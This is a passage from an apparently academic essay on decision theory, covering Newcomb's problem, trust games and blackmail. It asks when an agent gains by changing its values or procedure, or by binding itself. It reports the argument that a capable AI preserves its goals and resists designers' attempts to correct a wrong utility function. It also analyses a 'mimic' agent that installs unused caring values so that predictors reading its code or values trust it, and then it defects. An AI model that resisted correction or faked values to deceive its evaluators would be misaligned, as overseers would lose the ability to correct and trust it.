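Pride is harder to classify. The proud man cares about his own act of refusing, so the test of an unchosen outcome reveals little about him. But he weighs his pride against other things, as he would an ordinary value. If pride is worth 8.5 to him, he will refuse when he would lose 9 from exposure and pay when he would lose 10. Someone who follows FDT and faces an accurate enough blackmailer will refuse in both cases.

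Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, argue that Frank's theory of emotions amounts to constrained maximisation, the philosopher David Gauthier's rule of cooperating with people one expects to cooperate, even when defecting would benefit one more. They reject the game-theoretic model underlying Frank's theory and ask how much of the theory can survive without it. Schwarz says that FDT closely resembles Gauthier's proposal. If both comparisons are right, Frank's theory is itself close to FDT, which makes it an awkward source for an alternative.

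Schwarz can avoid the difficulty by treating guilt as a loss of utility like any other. A second mover who keeps the money gets 3 minus the pain of guilt, and one who repays gets 2. If the pain is greater than 1, CDT recommends repaying by its usual calculation. Collins describes guilt as a constraint on the "rational" course of action, which sounds more like Gauthier's rule. Either account could be true of human beings, but only an agent who weighs guilt as a loss of utility still follows CDT.

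### What the new values cost elsewhere

An agent that changes its values also acts on the new ones when nobody is predicting it. Suppose a new concern for others gains the agent 1 in a single trust game, but also leads it to make 20 other choices that each lose 0.1 by its original values. The total loss is 2, so the agent ends up worse off by 1 than if it had kept its original values. With ten such choices, it would break even.

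The weight determines which choices these are. An agent that gives other people's payoffs a weight of 0.6 will sacrifice 1 to give someone else more than about 1.67. With a weight of 1, it will do so for any benefit greater than 1. At any higher weight it will give its winnings from the trust game to the first mover, which defeats the purpose of being trusted. So in the examples here the useful range runs from just above 1/2 to 1, and the agent loses least with a weight near the bottom of that range. Even then, it cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma with someone it knows will defect, and gets 0 instead of 1.

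Pride can also lead to larger losses. Suppose a tax office demands 1 and will collect 5 if the agent refuses, whatever it expects the agent to do. An agent that values refusing demands at 8.5 will refuse and, by its original values, lose 4 more than if it had paid. This cancels the gain from four blackmailers leaving it alone.

*Preferences as Heuristics* (Mohlin and Rigos 2024) models a similar trade-off for a person who can't always tell which of two acts is better for him. If he develops a stronger preference for one act, he will miss it less often when it is best but take it more often when it isn't. The best preference for his environment balances these two errors. In this model, a taste for repaying could also help someone who tends to overlook occasions when repaying is in his interest, even if nobody predicts his behavior, but an agent that calculates perfectly wouldn't get this benefit.

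One reply to the objection is that few choices are private. Kitcher argues that games among our ancestors would have taken place in front of onlookers, who used what they saw to decide whom to join with later. A generous act that nobody foresaw might then still bring a reward. But a selfish agent following CDT would also count that reward, and would perform the same act without changing its values. The reply therefore reduces both what the agent loses by changing its values and its need to change them.

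A better reply is that changing procedure can also leave an agent worse off. Schwarz describes a man who knows that having children would make him miserable and has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. Schwarz concludes that FDT tells him to have children. No predictor is involved, and a man who followed CDT with some added kindness would have a much better life. This counts against adopting FDT in full, but Son-of-CDT would avoid the problem because the father made his choice long before the son could rewrite himself.

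The agent could also change its values more narrowly, by adding only a concern for this first mover's payoff in this game. It would then repay and otherwise act as before. Human feelings probably can't be so precise, but a program's utility function could be. But a value that applies to only one choice is hard to distinguish from an instruction to make that choice. General benevolence is plainly a change of values, but it is also the kind of change that would lose the agent the most in other situations.

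### Why an agent protects its values

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if its later versions still pursue it. Everitt and colleagues set out to formalise this argument, and their result seems to count against Schwarz's proposal. If a selfish agent foresees how a kinder successor would behave and judges that behaviour by its present values, it will see money going to other people and decline to change.

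Everitt and colleagues' result assumes that others don't respond to self-modification. Among predictors, goal preservation is only one reason against changing values, and the agent must weigh it against the better treatment it would receive if it changed them. Everitt and colleagues also define utility functions so that self-modification neither adds nor subtracts utility in itself. An agent that cared about remaining the kind of agent it is would also have to count the loss of its old values against the change.

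Whether the agent gains by changing its values depends on what it originally wanted. If it wanted its own welfare, and welfare means money, it only has to compare sums. If welfare includes enjoyment, the agent should also count the pleasure its successor will take in helping people and the distress it will feel at their losses. Some people think welfare is the satisfaction of whatever desires one has at the time. An agent that sought welfare in this sense could do well by acquiring desires that are easy to satisfy, even without a predictor.

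That agent resembles Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent, which judges each future by the utility function it will have then. In their model, utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and each step is weighted γ times as much as the one before. If the agent installs a function that always returns 1, it values its future at 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 - γ), the highest value possible. Schwarz's proposal need not lead to this, because he recommends kindness and pride for their effect on how other people treat the agent. But anyone who measures the benefit by how satisfied the successor is will get the wrong answer.

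An agent with a goal outside itself can't make this mistake so easily. Suppose it wants to cure as many people as possible of a disease. Its successor's satisfaction doesn't cure anyone, and the successor may be the only one working towards the goal. If the agent expects ten trust games and spends everything it earns on cures, it will earn 10 without changing and 20 if others trust it. Changing its values therefore helps only if the successor spends more than 10 of the 20 on cures. The agent should add a limited concern for its trading partners to its original goal, and should be very reluctant to replace that goal.

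The agent should also expect the change to last. Once others' treatment of the successor no longer depends on whether it changes again, Everitt and colleagues' result applies to the successor, which will protect its new values just as the original agent would have protected the old ones. If the original agent wants its concern for others to lapse after the trust game, it must therefore write that into the new values at the start.

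A mistake in choosing the values would last for the same reason. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent given the wrong utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. Similarly, a successor that puts a weight of 1 on other people's payoffs would not want to reduce it to 0.6, even if 0.6 would have earned the same trust with less sacrifice. Soares and Fallenstein's successor, which keeps the original preferences, would want to correct such a mistake.

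## The view that it need only bind itself to particular acts

An agent that adopts new values loses something whenever it acts on them for no reward. It can avoid this loss by binding itself to a single act and keeping its values and decision procedure unchanged.

### Fixing the act in advance

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, explain the power to bind oneself with a story about Eve. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to her one at a time, faster and faster, so that the offers end within an hour. She most wants to stay in the Garden of Eden and, second, to eat as much apple as she can. She may stay only if she takes finitely many pieces. One more piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one, so if she follows CDT and thinks her present choice has no influence on later ones, she takes every piece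 and loses the Garden. If she can bind herself, she can commit at the start to taking the first million pieces and no others, which leaves her no further decisions to make.

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz applies the idea to an agent that learns about the boxes before the predictor makes a forecast, and that turns its future self into an automaton sure to take only the opaque box. Schwarz thinks it uncontroversial that an agent should do this if it can. CDT also recommends it, because the binding influences the prediction, just as a rewrite before a scan does. If the predictor reads the agent accurately, a causal decision theorist would pay up to $999,000 for the power to bind itself. Later the agent leaves $1,000 in the clear box, which a causal decision theorist would never choose to do, but on Schwarz's account the agent doesn't choose anything at that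 point. He says a rational agent can't decide to take just one box, though it might end up taking just one.

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) separates two things that binding could mean. It could be an extra option that takes the agent straight to a plan's outcome, or the willpower to carry out any plan the agent has made. Meacham points out that willpower wouldn't help a causal decision theorist, because an agent that chose to stick to a plan contrary to CDT would no longer be following CDT. Binding therefore has to remove the later choice. It can also be partial, fixing what the agent does in a certain situation and leaving everything else open. An agent bound only to repay one particular first mover in the trust game gains 1, as a kinder agent would, and gives nothing away elsewhere.

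### What holds the agent to its plan

If the bound agent can reconsider in front of the boxes, it will take both, because it still follows CDT. So a mere resolution won't help. Eve can announce that she will stop after a million pieces, but after the millionth she will have a compelling reason to take the next one.

In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that an agent should treat its own future acts like the acts of another agent, since it directly controls only what it does now. The agent therefore needs an arrangement that it can make now and can't undo later. Arbital's agent could undo its arrangement, since it hired an assistant to threaten it and then paid to send him away. A program might delete the routine that would reconsider the choice. A person might arrange to forfeit $1,500 for touching the clear box, which would make taking both boxes $500 worse than taking one.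 This person still decides by CDT, but a predictor who foresees only the act will treat the program and the person alike.

People may be poor at strict commitment. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, an online defence of FDT, compares real commitment to hypnotic suggestion. He says that someone who resolves to wash the dishes tomorrow still has to decide tomorrow whether to wash them.

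How reliable the device must be depends on the problem. Arntzenius and colleagues note that if Eve had even a 0.0000001 chance of slipping at each piece, independent of the others, she would be virtually certain to take infinitely many. An agent that makes one choice between boxes can tolerate a small chance of failure.

### Whether rationality requires the power to bind

Without the power to bind herself, Eve ends up badly off even though each of her choices was rational by CDT's standard. According to Schwarz, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that ideally rational agents need this power, and he has some sympathy with that conclusion. Their paper makes a weaker claim, which is that lacking the power is not a deficiency in rationality, but rational agents should welcome it if they can get it.

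Meacham objects to what he takes them to conclude from this, that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents that can't bind themselves. He compares this to the case of a man who must choose between two cities, knowing that Death has almost certainly predicted which one he will visit and is waiting there. Some defenders of CDT let the man choose by tossing a coin whose outcome Death can't foresee. That raises his chance of survival from almost nothing to a half, which shows that he is now in a different situation. Gaining the power to bind itself also puts an agent in a different situation, with more options, and its success there doesn't excuse the theory's bad advice to agents without that power. Meacham adds that it would be desirable to be omniscient too, but we can't ignore what a theory recommends to agents who aren't.

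He would excuse a theory if no rule could do better without binding, but some rules can. His own example is cohesive decision theory, under which an agent should do whatever it would have bound itself to do, judged by its initial beliefs and values. He acknowledges an awkward consequence. Suppose a woman with a drinking problem likes the atmosphere of her local bar, and her best plan would be to go there and stay sober. Under the theory, she should go even if she expects to give in and drink, so acting as if one were bound can be dangerous when one is not.

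Meacham's objection concerns CDT's merits as a theory, so it gives an agent that already has the power to bind itself no reason to leave that power unused. But *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* takes a case from a book by Arif Ahmed which suggests that an agent won't always want this power. In this case, a clear box is empty, and an opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box. Before seeing the contents, the agent must also bet on whether the prediction was right. It may decide between the boxes by tossing a coin that the predictor can't foresee.

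| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that the prediction was right | $125 | -$75 |
| One box, bet that it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet that it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet that it was wrong | $175 | -$25 |

An agent that can't bind itself knows that it will later bet on the predictor. If it is confident that the predictor expected it to take one box, it compares the $125 it would get by taking one with the $25 it would get by taking both, and takes one. An agent that could fix both acts at once would notice the $175 in the last row and want to switch, but the predictor would have foreseen that inclination. Schwarz finds that such an agent can settle only on tossing the coin and betting against the predictor, for an expected $75, so the power to bind itself costs it $50. This result depends on the version of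 CDT he prefers, which picks the best of the choices an agent could stably make, and it assumes that the prediction has already been made. An agent that could bind itself before the prediction would fix the first plan and collect $125.

### Binding for problems one may never face

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent hears about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them, which is too late for binding to help. Schwarz therefore considers a stronger proposal, that we should all bind ourselves now to take one box in any Newcomb's problem we might meet. He says the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn endorses it.

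*Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) starts from a puzzle in which a scientist offers someone $10,000 for intending, by midnight, to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness. A brain scanner checks for the intention, and the reward doesn't depend on drinking the toxin. By noon there is no reason to drink, so it seems impossible to form the intention honestly. Spohn answers by separating the decision from the act. A decision made before midnight causes both the scanner's verdict and the drinking, and CDT, weighing both effects, recommends deciding to drink. Being decided, in Spohn's sense, includes refusing to reconsider.

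Spohn draws Newcomb's problem in the same way, with one decision causing both the prediction and the act. The decision must then come early enough to influence the predictor, even if the agent first hears of the boxes when standing in front of them. He suggests that the agent may have been "committed to one-box all along" and discovers this by deliberating, much as people find that they have long believed there are no polar bears in Africa. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

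Spohn explains how someone already committed could be rational, while Schwarz reads him as advising agents to become committed. The difference matters to an agent that finds it has always been disposed to take both boxes, because Spohn's argument gives it no way to change a prediction based on that disposition. In Meacham's extreme case, the predictor forecasts the choice before the agent is born, so even a causal decision theorist with unlimited power to bind itself leaves with $1,000.

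Such an agent can still influence readings that haven't happened yet, so it could benefit from binding itself before they do. If it bound itself to the best policy for every problem it might meet, it would have built the successor that Soares and Fallenstein describe. Schwarz notes that one might then let the agent choose deliberately, by asking which dispositions do well, and that this reasoning leads to theories such as FDT.

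### Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz rejects the claim that agents committed to taking one box will do better across all the problems they might face. He describes a game called Newcomb's Revenge, which has the same two boxes, with $1,000 in the clear one. A demon has tried to detect what the agent would do in the original Newcomb's problem. She puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she thinks the agent would take both boxes there, and nothing if she thinks it would take one.

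Everyone should take both boxes in this second game, including an agent committed to taking one box in the original game. Planning separately for each game doesn't help that agent, because the demon responds to its plan for the original.

| Commitment in Newcomb's problem | Payoff in Newcomb's problem | Payoff in Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

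Let q be the probability of meeting Newcomb's predictor and r the probability of meeting the demon, and suppose that both read the agent accurately after it has committed itself. Compared with remaining a two-boxer, a commitment to one box is worth

q × 999,000 - r × 1,000,000.

This is positive only if q is more than about 1.001 times r, so the agent should commit itself if it is even slightly more likely to meet the predictor than the demon. Schwarz thinks that neither is more far-fetched than the other, and that we can't say which commitment would do better without more information about the world. He also denies that the demon is less fair than the original predictor, which bears on whether such cases count against a decision theory.

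*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argues that the case depends on deception. Suppose the demon predicts the agent's choice by simulating the agent. If the simulated agent knew that it might be in the simulation and that the payoff depended on its answer, an FDT agent would answer "both boxes" and end up with $1,001,000. It loses only if its simulated self believes that it faces the ordinary problem. But an agent that has blindly bound itself to take one box whenever it seems to face Newcomb's problem cannot use this defence.

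### How common each kind of predictor is

A reader of Schwarz's post replied that people face problems like Newcomb's all the time but hardly ever meet vengeful demons. For example, others judge our character before deciding whether to trust us with money or power, and the reliable way to win that trust is to be trustworthy.

There is good reason to expect this imbalance, because a first mover who trusts people likely to repay gets 2 instead of 1, while the demon gives away $1,000,000 and gets nothing back. But a predictor could have a motive for behaving like the demon. For example, a firm that wants a negotiator who will break promises whenever doing so is profitable might hire only people it expects to keep the money in a trust game. An agent bound to repay would lose the job because of what it would do in a different situation.

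Another comment on the post casts doubt on the everyday examples, because real people already care about integrity, their reputation and the other person. If those concerns are enough to make someone repay, he gains nothing by binding himself to repay, so such encounters shouldn't count in favour of binding, however common they are.

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* tries to avoid estimating how common such predictors are by adding a mirror image of the demon, who rewards agents that would take one box in the original problem. She gives a committed one-boxer $1,001,000 and a two-boxer $1,000. If she is exactly as likely as the demon, their effects cancel out, and Newcomb's problem alone determines which type of agent does better. The arithmetic is correct, but the fact that a mirror image is easy to imagine is no evidence that the two are equally common.

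The stakes of each problem matter as much as how often it comes up. In the comments, a defender of the post describes a small Newcomb's problem with $1 and $1,000 in the boxes, and a version of the Revenge with $1 million and $1 billion. Committing to one box gains $999 in the first and loses $1 billion in the second, so the first would have to be about a million times as common for the commitment to come out ahead. He concludes that one can't say what a decision theory recommends, even in the small problem, without specifying which problems to consider and how much weight to give each.

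Neither Schwarz nor his critics offer any counts. To settle the question, one would need a sample of encounters in which people treated an agent according to a forecast of its behaviour. For each encounter, one would need to know whether the forecast concerned the agent's act in that encounter or another, how much depended on the forecast, and whether people would have treated an unbound agent the same way. An experiment could provide some of this information by giving only some participants a visible, enforceable commitment to repay, then comparing how lenders, employers and rivals treated the two groups.

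Until someone collects such evidence, the case for binding in advance is strongest when the agent has specific reason to expect that a predictor will read it without warning. If it will hear about each predictor before being read, it can wait and bind itself then, without having to guess how many demons there are.

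## What follows if the signal tracks acts, values or procedures

Whether an agent gains from changing itself can depend on which part of it the predictor can see. Suppose a selfish agent binds itself to repay in a trust game. A first mover who can predict what the agent will do will trust it, but one who judges people only by how much they care about others will find it as selfish as before and won't. In the second case, the agent gains nothing from the binding.

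### Where the predictor gets its information

Causal graphs help to say exactly what a predictor sees. In their graph of Newcomb's problem, MacDermott and colleagues separate the decision from the rule behind it. They give every other variable a second node of this kind too, called its mechanism, which fixes how the variable depends on its causes. The agent's decision rule affects the payoff along two paths:

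decision rule → decision → payoff

decision rule → prediction mechanism → prediction → payoff

A decision rule here is only a mapping from what the agent observes to what it does, whereas a decision procedure like CDT would explain why the agent has that mapping. A caring agent that follows CDT and a selfish agent with an unusual procedure might both have the rule "repay if trusted". The predictor in this graph would treat them alike, because it responds only to what an agent would do, not to the values or procedure behind it.

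The predictor needs to read the rule because the agent may see the result of the prediction before it acts. MacDermott and colleagues discuss a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. If the predictor forecast the act itself, an agent could falsify every forecast by taking one box if the million was missing and both if it was there. They avoid this by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing the million. The first mover in the trust game likewise needs to know what the agent would do if trusted.

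An agent's values affect its decision rule. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, describe a mouse that can go left or right and will probably find cheese on the right. If the mouse learns that someone has moved the cheese to the left, it will change its rule. Their graph therefore has an arrow from the mechanism of the mouse's utility to its decision rule. An agent's values belong at this utility node, which determines how much utility each outcome gives. MacDermott and colleagues leave the node out of their diagrams because it doesn't matter to their analysis, but a predictor who judged character would get its information from it.

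The decision procedure also comes before the decision rule. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) represents the procedure by a "rationality relation", which specifies the decision rules an agent might adopt given everything else in the game. The relation can pick out the best responses, but it can also describe an agent that accepts nearly the best, acts at random or minimises its expected utility. The paper treats the relation as an assumption about the agent and doesn't give it a node. If a predictor can read the procedure, or the agent can change it, the graph needs a node for the procedure with an arrow into the decision rule.

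| What the signal tracks | Where the arrow to the predictor starts | What alters the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | The decision rule | Any change in what the agent would do |
| Values | The utility mechanism | A change of values |
| Procedures | The node for the decision procedure | A change of procedure |

If the agent's decision rule causes the signal that the predictor reads, the agent's values and procedure can affect the prediction only by changing that rule. Someone who already knew the rule would learn nothing more about the prediction from the agent's values. If the values cause the signal, they are a common cause of the prediction and the act. A new procedure then changes what the agent does but not what the predictor expects, so it can't win the predictor's trust, just as taking only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem doesn't cause money to be in it.

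### Four types in the trust game

In the trust game the agent gets 1 if the first mover doesn't trust it, 2 if it is trusted and repays, and 3 if it is trusted and keeps the money. Consider four types of agent:

- A has selfish values and follows CDT, so it keeps the money.
- B has selfish values and a procedure that repays.
- C cares enough about the first mover to repay, and follows CDT.
- D has the same caring values as C, but its procedure isn't CDT. It ignores those values and keeps the money.

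Suppose the original agent, A, can turn itself into any of the other agents before a first mover reads it accurately. A first mover who reads acts trusts anyone who would repay. One who reads values trusts anyone who cares about him, because he assumes people act on their values. One who reads procedures trusts anyone not running CDT, perhaps because CDT agents have let him down before. All three first movers stick to their policies whatever happens. The table below is original to this report and gives payoffs measured by A's selfish values.

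| Type | Signal tracks acts | Signal tracks values | Signal tracks procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: selfish values, CDT | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: selfish values, procedure that repays | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C: caring values, CDT | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| D: caring values, procedure that keeps the money | 1 | 3 | 3 |

With act signals, the first mover can find out what the agent will do, and the agent's motive makes no difference. The agent therefore gains 1 by changing either its procedure or its values, and the choice between B and C depends on what it loses elsewhere from each change. If caring about the first mover also leads the agent into five private acts of generosity that each reduce its payoff by 0.1, becoming C is worth 0.5. A procedure that differs from CDT only in this game is worth the full 1, as is binding. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) formally models a similar case, in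 which one player can simulate the other before moving. If simulation is subsidised, the simulated player is in effect publicly committing to a strategy, and the other player responds to it.

If the signal tracks values, the agent can win the first mover's trust only by changing its values. B would repay if it got the chance, but the first mover sees a selfish agent and never gives it one. The same is true of an agent that has bound itself to repay but is still selfish. Becoming C is worth 1, and would still be worth 0.5 after the five acts of generosity.

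If the signal tracks procedures, C gains nothing. It would repay as reliably as B, but the first mover refuses to trust it because it runs CDT. Binding an agent to one act doesn't help either if that agent still counts as running CDT. The result depends heavily on how the predictor classifies agents. Soares and Fallenstein describe the successor that CDT recommends as a variant of CDT, so a first mover might or might not count it as running CDT.

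B's procedure repays regardless of the signal, so it isn't FDT. A selfish FDT agent that knew what the first mover was reading would repay only if repaying affected whether he trusted it. It would get 2 with act signals and 1 with value signals. With procedure signals it would get 3, because a first mover who trusts everyone but CDT agents will trust it even if it keeps the money. He would be right to expect FDT agents to repay people who read their acts, but he is reading only their procedure.

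### When the change and the signal don't match

In the trust game, an agent that makes the wrong change loses nothing by it, apart from any harmful side effects, because an agent the first mover doesn't trust has no further choice to make. In blackmail, the wrong change can leave the victim worse off. He gets 0 if no threat comes, -1 if he pays and -9 if he refuses. Suppose he can acquire a procedure that refuses, enough pride to refuse under CDT, or pride together with a procedure that ignores it and pays. The blackmailer threatens people she expects to pay if her signal tracks acts, people without pride if it tracks values, and people who run CDT if it tracks procedures.

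| Victim | Signal tracks acts | Signal tracks values | Signal tracks procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pride, CDT | -1 | -1 | -1 |
| No pride, procedure that refuses | 0 | -9 | 0 |
| Pride, CDT | 0 | 0 | -9 |
| Pride, procedure that pays | -1 | 0 | 0 |

If a victim changes only his procedure and the blackmailer reads values, she sees no pride in him and makes the threat. He refuses, suffers the exposure, and ends up 8 worse off than if he had not changed. If v is the probability that she reads values, his expected gain from the change is (1 - v) - 8v, which is positive only if v is less than 1/9. Likewise, a man who acquires pride gains only if the probability of meeting a blackmailer who targets CDT agents is less than 1/9.

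A mismatch can also leave an agent worse off in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box only for people with a taste for taking one box. An agent that lacks this taste but follows a procedure of always taking one box will find the box empty and get nothing, whereas an ordinary CDT agent would get $1,000.

This makes a rigid procedure riskier than FDT for an agent that can find out what the predictor reads. If threatened by a blackmailer who judges targets by their pride, an FDT agent would see that refusing does nothing to prevent such threats, and it would pay.

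An agent that doesn't know what the predictor reads could change both its values and its procedure. An agent with caring values and a procedure that repays gets 2 in the trust game with every kind of signal, and a proud man with a procedure that refuses gets 0 in every column of the blackmail table. Making both changes removes the risk of making only the wrong one, but one change might have been enough, and the agent still has the unwanted side effects of caring.

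### The advantage of a mimic

D does better than the others when the signal shows only values or only procedures. By A's selfish standard, becoming D is worth 2 in either case, while honestly becoming C or B is worth at most 1. CDT therefore recommends D if the predictor is sure to read values, and some agent that keeps the money if the predictor is sure to read procedures. The first mover gets 0 from D, less than the 1 he would get by trusting nobody, so he has reason to change his policy if he can.

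D needs its caring values only to deceive a value reader. A procedure reader would also trust a selfish agent with some other procedure that keeps the money, so a mimic needs to change only its procedure to deceive a procedure reader. To deceive a value reader, a mimic must become caring and then prevent itself from acting on its new values, either by adopting a procedure that ignores them or by binding itself to keep the money.

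This puts D's procedure in conflict with its values. Suppose D gives the first mover's payoff a weight of 0.6. By D's values, repaying is worth 2 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2, and keeping the money is worth 3. If D used CDT to make decisions about its own design, it would take the first opportunity to rewrite itself to repay. The original agent must therefore ensure that the new procedure ignores the caring values in those decisions too, or that D cannot rewrite itself before it has the money.

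The possibility of mimicry also complicates the claim that an agent can benefit from being irrational. A commenter on Schwarz's post suggested that the agent benefits when others *consider* it irrational, even if it is perfectly rational. In Newcomb's problem, for example, it would be best if the predictor expected the agent to take one box and the agent then took both. Schwarz replied that there is still a sense in which the agent would do better if it really were irrational and always had been, because the predictor would then very likely have put the million in the box. Which of them is right depends on the signal. An agent that wouldn't repay can still have a reputation for repaying if the signal tracks values or procedures, but not if it accurately tracks acts. When such an agent does have that reputation, it gains more from it than an agent that would repay.

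A mimic has less to exploit in the blackmail case than in the trust game, where the first mover hands over the money before the agent acts. If the blackmailer reads values, a proud man whose procedure is to pay gets 0, the same as a proud man who would really refuse, because neither is threatened. The mimic does better only if the blackmailer threatens him by mistake, since he then loses 1 instead of 9.

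An agent that is unsure what the signal tracks can compare mimicry with changing both its values and its procedure. Let a be the probability that the first mover reads acts. Mimicry by becoming D gains 2 if he reads values or procedures and nothing if he reads acts, so its expected gain is 2(1 - a). An agent with caring values and a procedure that repays gains 1 whichever of the three he reads. Leaving aside any other losses from the changes, mimicry is better only if a is less than 1/2. In blackmail, making both changes gains 1 and mimicry gains 1 - a, so a mimic never does better against an accurate reader.

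### What one part of an agent reveals about the rest

A mimic succeeds because the predictor fills in what it can't see by assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no such assumption follows from the evidence. They represent an agent as a pair, a reward function R and a "planner" p that turns it into a policy π, so that

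p(R) = π.

The reward function R corresponds to the agent's values, and the planner p to its decision procedure. The first theorem is that for any reward function and any policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. This is true because a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. D's procedure is a planner of this kind, at least in the trust game. So a first mover who knows only an agent's values, even perfectly, can't tell whether the agent will repay.

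Acts also don't determine values, since A and D act alike, and so do B and C. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because for any plausible pair of values and planner, there is another of about the same complexity with the opposite values and a planner that tries to satisfy them as badly as possible. Some of the simplest pairs are absurd, such as an agent with no preferences and a planner that just outputs the policy.

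A predictor who knows more than one part can do better. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, a 2022 paper that builds on this theorem, notes that the values and planner together contain more information than the policy, and assumes that someone who knows the planner and the policy can deduce the values. That works for C, because an agent that follows CDT and repays with no later reward at stake must value something about repaying. It doesn't work for D, because D's procedure would keep the money whatever D valued, so the procedure and the act together don't reveal its values. But a first mover who knew both the values and the procedure of each of the four types could work out how each would act, and would treat them exactly as an act reader does.

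Most first movers care about what an agent will do, and look at its values or decision procedure only because its future acts are hard to observe. An agent considering a change must therefore ask what the first mover wants to know and what evidence the first mover uses.

### What the standard predictors read

Newcomb's predictor usually tracks acts, since it fills the box for anyone it expects to take one box, whatever the reason. In Nozick's original version, the predictor also tracks procedures to a small extent, because he leaves the opaque box empty if he expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin. An agent that takes one box because of a coin toss therefore gets nothing, while one that reasons its way to the same act gets $1,000,000. Arbital's Upsilon, who rewards alphabetical choosers, explicitly tracks procedures, and so does the person Schwarz imagines who punishes agents for following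 FDT. The demon in Newcomb's Revenge tracks acts, but in a different problem from the one the agent is facing.

An agent that can rewrite its decision procedure before the reading can escape punishment for having that procedure, as Upsilon's case shows. A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that no decision theory can escape punishment for being the theory it is, but this is true only of an agent that must keep its procedure.

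A blackmailer wants to know whether the victim will pay, so ideally she would predict his act directly. In practice she may have to predict it from his values, by judging whether he is proud or timid, and her prediction then has the weakness described above. She has no reason to care whether he would refuse out of pride or because he follows FDT. But if she can detect only pride, she will still threaten a victim who would refuse because he follows FDT.

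MacDermott and colleagues point out that other agents can inspect or duplicate an AI system's source code or its weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training. A reader who has the code may still not know what it will do, and the signal depends on how the reader examines it. A reader who runs the code on the choice in question gets an act signal. One who looks for a utility function and finds a term for other people's payoffs gets a value signal. D's code would contain such a term even though D's procedure never uses it. A reader who recognises a standard algorithm gets a procedure signal.

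The code may also cover only part of the agent. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024), Bob sends a robot to offer Alice an investment, and Alice can simulate the robot but not Bob. The robot may randomise in a way she can't foresee, so by simulating it she can learn how likely it is to cheat her, but not whether it will. She also can't learn how Bob decides which robot to send, so she can't safely treat his other robots the same way.

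An exact copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma has the same effect as an act signal, although the copy is not a reader. The agent and its copy have the same values and the same procedure, so a D-like agent that defects despite caring about its opponent will face another defector, and each will get 1. MacDermott and colleagues draw the shared source code as a common cause of the two players' rules, so neither rule affects the other. A version of CDT that chooses rules instead of acts therefore still defects against its twin, although it takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

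People who judge character mostly judge values. Frank's blush reveals discomfort at lying, which a selfish agent might not feel even if its decision procedure makes it repay. Someone who relied on blushes would then wrongly distrust that agent, while trusting a person who blushes easily but cheats anyway. Other people infer character from behaviour, which by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem requires assumptions that behaviour can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about who is being irrational, and conclude that people must share such assumptions. The assumptions work reasonably well among people whose minds are similar, but an agent that has redesigned itself is the kind most likely to violate them.

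People can sometimes infer procedures too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work on simple economic games in which agents infer how far ahead an opponent plans and how impulsive it is. Those are features of how someone decides, but inferring them falls far short of distinguishing CDT from FDT.

A predictor may even respond to something outside the agent. In a case that a reader of Schwarz's post proposed and Schwarz restated, Alice gives Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She has read about FDT and worked out that it recommends returning the $9, since he then keeps $11. If it didn't, she would have given him only $10. But Alice is responding to the theory's recommendation, not to anything about Fred, who would get the $20 even if he had never heard of FDT. If he adopts FDT before Monday, he loses $9 and doesn't change how she treats him.

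### Finding out what a predictor reads

A predictor's record of success may not show what it reads. Suppose it has judged 1,000 people, of whom 600 are A, 390 are C, 5 are B and 5 are D. A value reader will be wrong only about the ten Bs and Ds, so it will be right 99% of the time. An act reader that makes occasional mistakes could have the same record. But an A who turns into a B will get 1 from the value reader and almost always 2 from the act reader. The record does rule out a procedure reader that trusts everyone but CDT agents, since it would have been wrong about all 390 Cs. In a population of mainly As and Bs, procedure readers would do well and value readers would be wrong about all the Bs.

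These records are uninformative because values, procedures and acts tend to go together in people who haven't modified themselves. An experiment could separate them. MacDermott and colleagues suggest learning the effects of different decision rules by assigning them to agents at random and recording what happens. To learn what a predictor reads, one would assign values and procedures separately, producing agents of all four types, and see which it trusted.

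| Types that the first mover trusts | What he reads |
|---|---|
| B and C | Acts |
| C and D | Values |
| B and D | Procedures |
| C only | Values and procedures, and he requires both caring values and CDT |

The last pattern would come from a cautious first mover who trusts only agents with both familiar motives and a familiar way of acting on them. He would not lose money to any of the four types, but he would turn away B, who would have repaid him. With such a first mover, an agent gains by becoming caring but loses that gain if it also gives up CDT. Changing both values and procedure is therefore safe only with the three simpler kinds of first mover.

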